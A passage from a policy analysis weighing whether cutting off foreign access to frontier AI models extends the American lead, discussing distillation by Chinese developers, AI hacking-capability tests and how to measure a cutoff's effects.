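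By autumn, the same may have been true of GPT-6 Astra's ability to break into AISI's Zero Energy network. If no open-weight model can do this yet, cutting off access to Astra denies attackers an ability that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed that test, could not give them. A cutoff is therefore most useful just after a large jump in ability, and applying it to older models sacrifices foreign sales for very little security.

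### The argument that months matter

Anthropic's paper on 2028 argues that even a temporary lead gives democracies time to secure their networks and set rules for AI. It adds that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. The paper puts the current American lead at several months or more and says policymakers could extend it to 12 to 24 months.

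Cutting off access could make use of the existing American lead even if Chinese developers aren't copying American models. Hostile users who could otherwise rent a model on its first day would have to wait for a substitute, which currently takes roughly four to seven months to arrive. If Chinese developers would have progressed at the same speed anyway, this delay is the whole gain from a cutoff.

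Anthropic also argues that access shortens the lead, because Chinese developers copy American models and use them as research tools. If this access saves the developers three months, cutting it off completely would extend a five-month lead to eight months, but if it saves them only two weeks, the lead would barely change. The case for a lasting advantage depends on how much copying contributes, which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

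Policymakers would have to add 7 to 19 months to extend a five-month lead to Anthropic's range of 12 to 24. The paper does not propose to do this through restrictions on model access alone. It calls chips the most important ingredient and also recommends stopping smuggling and the use of foreign data centres, but it doesn't say how many months each measure would add. Tighter chip controls could lengthen the lead even if copying contributed almost nothing.

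Mythos Preview is a partial test of what restricting access achieves. Anthropic kept it from the general public, American or foreign, a stricter limit than the June order imposed. Reports of unauthorised use involve small groups, and there is no public evidence that Z.ai copied the model. Yet Z.ai produced a similar one in about five months. Restricting a single model did not keep its abilities rare for long, though nobody knows whether Z.ai would have been faster if it could have bought access.

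Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation of both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8", two commercially available models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond, and a suggestion by outside testers is weak evidence. If the researchers are right, withholding only the most dangerous model leaves copiers with the general coding ability they need. To deny them that ability, the United States would have to restrict much of what American developers sell.

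Z.ai also trained GLM-5.3 on hacking directly, by letting it practise in controlled environments. Copying Claude through ordinary accounts would have been a poor way to learn this skill, since Claude's safeguards block many requests for exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind the American models on exploits. If so, developers' safeguards already limit what copiers learn about hacking, and a rival can close the rest of the gap with its own training.

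### Denial of use, denial of copying and delay

Supporters of a cutoff may want to deny use, so that a hostile group can no longer get the work done; to deny copying, so that a rival developer loses training data it needs; or to delay an adversary in getting a comparable model. A cutoff can achieve one of these goals without the others, so each needs its own measurement.

The number of accounts Anthropic closes does not show how much use it has prevented, because a group that lost its accounts may have moved to GLM-5.3. Investigators could record which model, if any, the attackers used in each serious breach. If hostile groups switched to open-weight models after a cutoff and broke into as many networks as before, the cutoff would have denied them very little. If they broke into fewer well-defended networks while other attackers' break-ins did not fall, the cutoff would probably have worked.

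Anthropic's report that distillers now harvest far less of Claude's reasoning shows that they have lost data. To show that this loss has held back their models, researchers would have to find that the next Chinese models improve more slowly at the skills their makers had been copying from Claude than at those the makers had trained mostly by themselves. If both kinds of skill improve as fast as before, the companies have either found other data or never needed much of Claude's.

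Delay is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe when the substitute would have arrived without the cutoff. The June order also lasted only 18 days, which is too short to detect an effect when estimates of the gap differ by three months. Researchers could instead compare two closed models from April. AISI recorded unusually large jumps in hacking ability for both Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold much more widely. If open-weight developers took much longer to match Mythos Preview than GPT-5.5 on tests they had not seen, after allowing for any difference in the two models' abilities, restricted access may have slowed them down. The comparison would probably understate the effect, because a company that copied GPT-5.5 would also have moved closer to matching Mythos Preview.
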